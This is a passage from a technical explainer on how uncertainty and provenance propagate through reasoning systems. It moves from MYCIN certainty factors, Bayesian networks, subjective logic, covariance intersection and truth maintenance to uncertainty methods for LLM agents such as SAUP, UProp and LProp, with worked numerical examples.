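The figures for 20 premises match those for the 20 lottery tickets, the book with independent claims, and the set of claims that are either all true or all false. Choosing a rule means assuming how the premises depend on each other, and here that assumption determines whether the conclusion is nearly certain or has no support.

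RUM stored the evidence for a claim separately from the evidence against it. A claim with 0.3 for and 0.1 against has 0.6 undecided, which a single probability would not show. If the two values added up to more than 1, the system looked for the source of the conflict. Bonissone also wanted such systems to withdraw conclusions when reliable new evidence contradicted them. RUM's designers banned rules that form a loop to keep the system fast, because most combination rules would have kept reducing the values around the loop until they reached 0.

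### MYCIN's certainty factors

MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford wrote in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, gave each conclusion a certainty factor between −1 and 1. If two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors a and b, it combined them as:

a + b × (1 − a)

Two factors of 0.6 combine to give 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.84, and a third raises the total to about 0.94. The program would get the same results even if the second and third reports merely repeated the first, in which case the factor should stay at 0.6.

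David Heckerman showed in the 1980s that this rule conflicts with MYCIN's own definition of a certainty factor. Under the definition, the result could depend on the order in which the evidence arrived, but the rule gives the same result in any order. He also found a different definition that makes the rule valid. Let λ be how many times more likely the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. For evidence that supports the conclusion:

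certainty factor = 1 − 1/λ

A factor of 0.6 then means that λ is 2.5. For two pieces of evidence with this factor, the λ values multiply to 6.25, which gives a combined factor of 1 − 1/6.25 = 0.84, as in MYCIN. Multiplying is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once you know whether the conclusion is true, so the rule depends on this independence.

Heckerman's definition also means that a certainty factor measures how much the evidence should change a belief, not how strong the belief should be. If only 1% of patients have an infection, evidence with a combined factor of 0.84 raises the probability to about 6%, so a doctor who read 0.84 as a probability would greatly overestimate the chance of infection.

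MYCIN still did well when specialists compared its advice with doctors' advice. A rough estimate of certainty can be good enough when the same antibiotic would treat several of the likely infections.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents dependence as arrows between variables. Judea Pearl developed the approach in the 1980s. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. The probability of any complete set of values is the product of the matching entries:

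P(all the values) = product of P(each value, given the values of its parents)

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of carrying a bacterium. A test is positive for 90% of carriers and 20% of other people. Two clerks each copy the result into a different record, and each copies it correctly 95% of the time. Both records say "positive". The network has an arrow from the bacterium to the test and one from the test to each record. To find how likely two positive records are, the program adds up both possibilities for the test:

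- For a carrier, the probability is 0.9 × 0.95² + 0.1 × 0.05², or 0.8125.
- For anyone else, it is 0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.05², or 0.1825.

The probability that the patient is a carrier is therefore 0.8125/(0.8125 + 0.1825), or 82%. One record alone would have given 79%. The second adds little because it only guards against a copying mistake. A program that treated the two records as separate tests would have calculated 93%.

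A Bayesian network can describe 20 yes-or-no variables with at most 80 probabilities if no variable depends directly on more than two others. A table of every combination of values would need over a million. Someone still has to supply the network's probabilities or learn them from data, and exact calculation can become impractically slow when many of the variables are linked.

Omitting an arrow from the network is as harmful here as omitting a covariance from the error formula. If the designer didn't know that both records came from one test, the network would represent them as two tests and give the wrong answer, 93%, even with no mistake in the calculation.

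### Subjective logic

Networks usually hold exact probabilities, so they don't distinguish the well-tested coin from the bent one that nobody had tossed. Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed, has a separate entry for lack of evidence. It represents an opinion about a claim as three numbers that add up to 1. After r observations for the claim and s against it, they are:

- belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)
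- disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

When a program needs a single probability, it takes the belief plus a share of the uncertainty. That share is the base rate, the probability of the claim before any evidence. With a base rate of 0.5 for heads, the two coins look like this:

| Coin | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bent, never tossed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
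| Bent, ten heads in ten tosses | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Tested, 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0002 | 0.5 |

A Bayesian who starts with every bias equally likely also gets 0.92, because the two methods are equivalent with these settings. The base rate and the number 2 in the formulas now express that exact starting assumption, so anyone who objected to it as too precise could object to these values too.

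Combining opinions again requires knowing whether they are independent. When two people have each watched the bent coin land heads ten times, a program should add up their observations only if the tosses were different. Subjective logic has separate operations for different tosses and shared ones, but the user must pick the right one. Adding up observations of the same tosses would cut the uncertainty from 0.17 to 0.09 with no new evidence.

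### Covariance intersection

In 1997, Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection, a cautious way to combine two estimates when nobody knows whether they share an error.

Suppose two sensors estimate a drone's position. The first has a variance of 1 square metre from east to west and 16 from north to south, and the second has the reverse. If the errors are independent, the usual method adds the reciprocals of the variances, which gives a combined variance of 1/(1 + 1/16), or 0.94, in each direction. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the reciprocals instead:

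1/v = w/v₁ + (1 − w)/v₂

The weight w can be anything from 0 to 1, and a program usually picks the value that minimizes the final uncertainty. Here that value is one half, which gives a variance of 1.88 in each direction. The typical error is 1.4 metres, compared with about 1.0 under the assumption of independence.

If neither sensor's estimate understates its error, the combined estimate won't either, however the two errors are correlated. This is useful for groups of robots that share estimates, because a robot may receive its own earlier estimate back from a neighbour. Combining an estimate with a copy of itself with this method leaves the variance unchanged.

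Covariance intersection wastes information when the errors are independent. Averaging readings from two independent thermometers of equal quality halves the variance, but covariance intersection leaves it unchanged. The method also doesn't protect against a sensor whose stated accuracy is higher than its actual accuracy.

### Recording what a conclusion rests on

All these numbers measure how doubtful a conclusion is. To identify which conclusions to withdraw when a premise turns out to be false, a program also needs provenance, a record of the sources and assumptions behind each conclusion.

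#### Truth maintenance

Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system in 1979. It stores each belief together with its justifications, the other beliefs that support it. Suppose the courier's program has recorded the following:

| Belief | Justification |
|---|---|
| The label says town A | Assumption |
| The van is on time | Assumption |
| The parcel goes through the northern depot | The label says town A |
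| The parcel will arrive on Friday | It goes through the northern depot, and the van is on time |
| The parcel weighs 2 kg | Reading from the scales |
| The postage is £4 | The parcel weighs 2 kg |

The sender then phones to say that the parcel is for town B, and the program withdraws the first assumption. That assumption was the only justification for the northern depot, so the program withdraws the depot too, and then the Friday arrival, which depended on the depot. It keeps the weight and the postage, because neither depended on the town. If the sender had also paid for guaranteed Friday delivery, the arrival date would have had a second justification, and the program would have kept it.

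In Tempe, a record like this would have shown that Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions came from the sensors and didn't depend on her label, so Uber's software could have kept them when the label changed.

Doyle's system also requires every belief to trace back to something other than itself. This rule would have prevented the courier's program from using its own predicted delivery date to support its reading of the address.

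The system keeps only one set of beliefs at a time, so comparing alternatives is slow. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version stores each conclusion with every minimal set of assumptions that would support it. "Friday" would have two such sets, one with the label and the punctual van, the other with only the guaranteed delivery. If two assumptions turn out to contradict each other, the program rules out every set that contains both. It can therefore compare town A and town B without redoing the work. This can take a lot of computation, since every added assumption doubles the number of possible combinations.

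Neither version measures how probable anything is. When a contradiction appears, the record shows which assumptions can't all be true, but not which of them is false. Withdrawing a belief also can't undo an action, such as a message telling the customer to stay at home on Friday.

#### Databases with lineage

Trio, a database project at Stanford in the 2000s, combined provenance with probabilities. An entry could have a confidence and a lineage, which lists the entries it came from.

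Suppose a database holds "Ortiz works at Acme" and "Patel works at Acme", each with a probability of 0.8, and "Acme is in Leeds", with a probability of 0.9. It derives that Ortiz works in Leeds with probability 0.72, and the same for Patel. A user asks how likely it is that at least one of them works in Leeds. Treating the two derived entries as independent gives 1 − 0.28², or about 0.92. The lineage shows that both depend on the same entry about Acme, so the correct probability is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2²), or about 0.86.

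These calculations can become very slow when many derived entries share sources. They also treat the original entries as independent. If both employment records came from one out-of-date staff list and nobody recorded that, the database's probabilities would still be overconfident.

### Carrying uncertainty through a language-model agent's steps

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that errors in different steps are correlated because each step depends on the agent's earlier output. It adds that a confidence score for the final step comes too late, because the agent needs an estimate of how reliable its work is while it can still change its approach.

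A score for the whole task has to combine the scores of its steps. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) mentions multiplying the steps' probabilities or taking the lowest one, which are also two of RUM's rules. For ten steps at 0.95 each, multiplying gives 0.60 and taking the lowest gives 0.95.

#### SAUP

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, start with an uncertainty for each step, based on the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. They multiply it by a weight and combine the steps as:

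U = √(average of (weight × step uncertainty)²)

Squaring the uncertainties gives a single very doubtful step more influence on the result than it would have in a plain average. Suppose three equally weighted steps have uncertainties of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2. Using only the final step gives 0.2, a plain average gives 0.43, and this formula gives 0.54. The result is a score, not a probability, because it can exceed 1. For example, doubling the middle step's weight raises it to 1.05.

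The weight should be high when the agent has gone off track. SAUP estimates this from how far the agent's work has drifted from the question and how poorly its actions match what the tools returned. A small statistical model trained on human-labelled examples turns these distances into weights.

The researchers tested how often a randomly chosen wrong answer got a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, where 50% is no better than guessing:

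| Questions and model | Best method using one step | All steps, equal weights | SAUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, Llama 3 70B | 61% | 63% | 78% |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4o | 71% | 72% | 81% |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3 70B | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 77% | 78% | 78% |
| MMLU, GPT-4o | 61% | 61% | 63% |

Nearly all the large gains are on StrategyQA, and Zhao and colleagues used only 229 of its yes-or-no questions. On HotpotQA with GPT-4o, equal weights did very slightly better than SAUP. The researchers acknowledge that the weights may not suit other tasks and depend on labels that are expensive to collect.

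A later test suggests that the benefit depends on the implementation and the available data. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) adapted SAUP's weighting to records that lacked the agent's separate reasoning text and had no such labels. The adapted weighting beat equal weights in only 7 of 15 comparisons. Because it differed from SAUP, this result is better evidence of how well the idea transfers than of how well the original method works.

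#### UProp

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate the doubt that arises at a step from the doubt it inherits:

total uncertainty of a step = uncertainty given the earlier decisions + uncertainty inherited from them

Suppose an agent can't tell which of two files a user wants to delete, picks one at random, and then writes the command to delete it. Once it has picked a file, the command is certain, so the first term is 0. But it could just as easily have picked the other file, so the total uncertainty, measured as entropy, is ln 2, or about 0.69. All of that uncertainty is inherited from the choice of file, so a method that measured uncertainty only at the last step would show complete confidence.

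Calculating exactly how much uncertainty a step inherits from earlier steps would mean exploring every path the agent might have taken, so UProp estimates it by sampling. By default, it runs the whole task ten times and draws ten possible decisions at every step. A step passes on more uncertainty to later steps when its possible decisions differ more from one another.

On tasks where an agent gives commands to a Linux computer, UProp scored an average of 77% across five models, on the same scale as SAUP. The best older method, averaged over the steps, scored 75%. On StrategyQA, the scores were 63% and 59%. Removing the inherited part lowered the score on the Linux tasks by 4 to 7 percentage points, which supports the idea behind the method, though the overall gain is modest.

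UProp takes a lot of computation, since a five-step task needs about 500 sampled decisions instead of five. Running a task ten times also requires a copy of the computer that can be reset, because an agent can't delete the same real file ten times. UProp measures how different two decisions are by comparing their text, so it scores commands to delete report-1 and report-7 as almost identical.

#### What one component passes to the next

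A good uncertainty score doesn't help if the next component never receives it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents usually pass on a finished product, such as a search query or a filled-in form. A near-tie can produce the same form as a confident choice, and the next component may trust the form too much because it is complete and valid. In the paper's tests, passing on a signal of uncertainty reduced the next component's overconfidence for every model tested.

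A single number still leaves out the alternatives. If a component receives only "town A" and a probability of 60%, it has a sign that the answer is uncertain but no information about other possible readings of the label. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, passes on a list of possible answers with a weight for each, together with some of the model's internal state. Suppose the list gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, and new evidence is four times as likely if B is right. The weights become 0.6 and 1.6, so B now has a probability of about 73%. LProp learns how much each new piece of evidence should change the weights.

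LProp gave the best answers in all eight settings the researchers tried and used the fewest tokens. SAUP and UProp did poorly in the same tests. On StrategyQA, with two small models, SAUP scored 51% both times and UProp scored 46% and 52%, all close to guessing. However, neither SAUP nor UProp was designed for one model passing its conclusion to another, as happened in these tests, and the researchers were comparing their own method with its rivals. LProp also needs training and access to a model's internal state, and its list of possible answers is fixed, although the list can include an entry for "anything else".

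When many agents work together, one agent may receive results from several others. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) argues that methods for tracking uncertainty in a single agent don't transfer directly to this case, and it tracks uncertainty along the connections between agents.

#### Confidence and sources in an agent's memory

SAUP and UProp need repeated samples, word probabilities or labelled examples. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that developers who use a company's model over the internet often have none of these. The paper describes an alternative called Uncertainty-Aware Memory, in which the agent's history of actions includes its stated confidence at each step and a short explanation. The agent can then take earlier doubts into account at later steps without additional calls to the model.

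The result is only as good as the stated confidence, which is often too high. In the LProp tests, a method that stores confidence in this way and reconsiders doubtful steps scored 70% on a set of yes-or-no questions with one model but 42% with another. With the second model, wrong answers tended to look more certain than right ones.

Stored confidence can also become outdated, as Shi and colleagues warn. Suppose an agent reads on a supplier's website that delivery takes five days and saves this with 90% confidence. It then uses this figure to draw up a schedule and send a customer a quote. A month later, the website lists ten days, but the agent's memory still contains the five-day figure with 90% confidence.

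If the entry also included the web address, the date and a list of what depended on it, the agent could check the page again and find the schedule and the quote that relied on the entry. This is Doyle's method applied to an agent's notes. The software around the model should record the source automatically, because the model can also make mistakes when it writes its own source notes.

### The methods compared

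| Method | What it stores | How it handles dependence | Main cost | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error formula | A value and its standard deviation | Covariance, if someone supplies it | Very low | Treating a measurement as exact |
| Monte Carlo and Uncertain&lt;T&gt; | Many samples of each value | Links that someone describes | Repeated calculation | Treating a measurement as exact, or an uncertain comparison as settled |
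| Intervals | Lowest and highest values | Allows for any link | Low, but results can be too wide | Picking one value when the evidence allows several |
| Certainty factors | One number per conclusion | Assumes independence | Very low | Treating a likely conclusion as proved |
| Bayesian network | A table for each variable | Arrows between variables | Many numbers, sometimes slow | Best-guess inference and double counting |
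| Subjective logic | Belief, disbelief and uncertainty | The user picks the operation | Low | Mistaking little evidence for balanced evidence |
| Covariance intersection | An estimate and its covariance | Safe for any link | Wasted information | Counting a shared error as independent evidence |
| Truth maintenance | Justifications or sets of assumptions | Records what supports what | Can grow very quickly | Keeping conclusions after their premise has gone |
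| Database with lineage | Probabilities and sources | Finds shared entries | Sometimes slow | Double counting |
| SAUP | A weighted score for the steps | Only indirectly, through the weights | Labelled examples | Judging a task by its last step |
| UProp | Samples of decisions at each step | Estimates what each step inherits | Hundreds of samples | Forgetting that an earlier step was a guess |

The error formula is usually enough for a single calculation with small, well-understood errors. An agent that takes many steps probably needs both a measure of confidence and a record of sources, since neither can replace the other.

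### Errors that nobody put into the model

None of these methods can account for a source of error that their designers left out. The engineers behind the Schiaparelli lander believed that a saturated gyroscope would throw off its orientation estimate by at most about 3 degrees. With that figure, a Monte Carlo calculation would have given the altitude computed from a 4 km radar distance a margin of error of about 5 metres. The real orientation error was 165 degrees, and the computed altitude was below the ground. The small margin of error would have made the wrong altitude look more trustworthy.

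The same applies to a missing arrow in a network or an unrecorded source in a database. Comparing a system's margins with actual results can show that the margins are too small, as conformal prediction does for ranges, but only once those results are available.

A designer can also reserve some probability for explanations the system doesn't know about. Suppose a system assigns a total of 99% to the explanations it knows about and 1% to "something else". It then gets a reading that has a 1% chance under any known explanation and a 50% chance under "something else". The probability of "something else" rises from 1% to 34%, which is enough to justify stopping to check. But the 50% is a guess, since nobody can say how likely a reading is under an explanation they haven't thought of.
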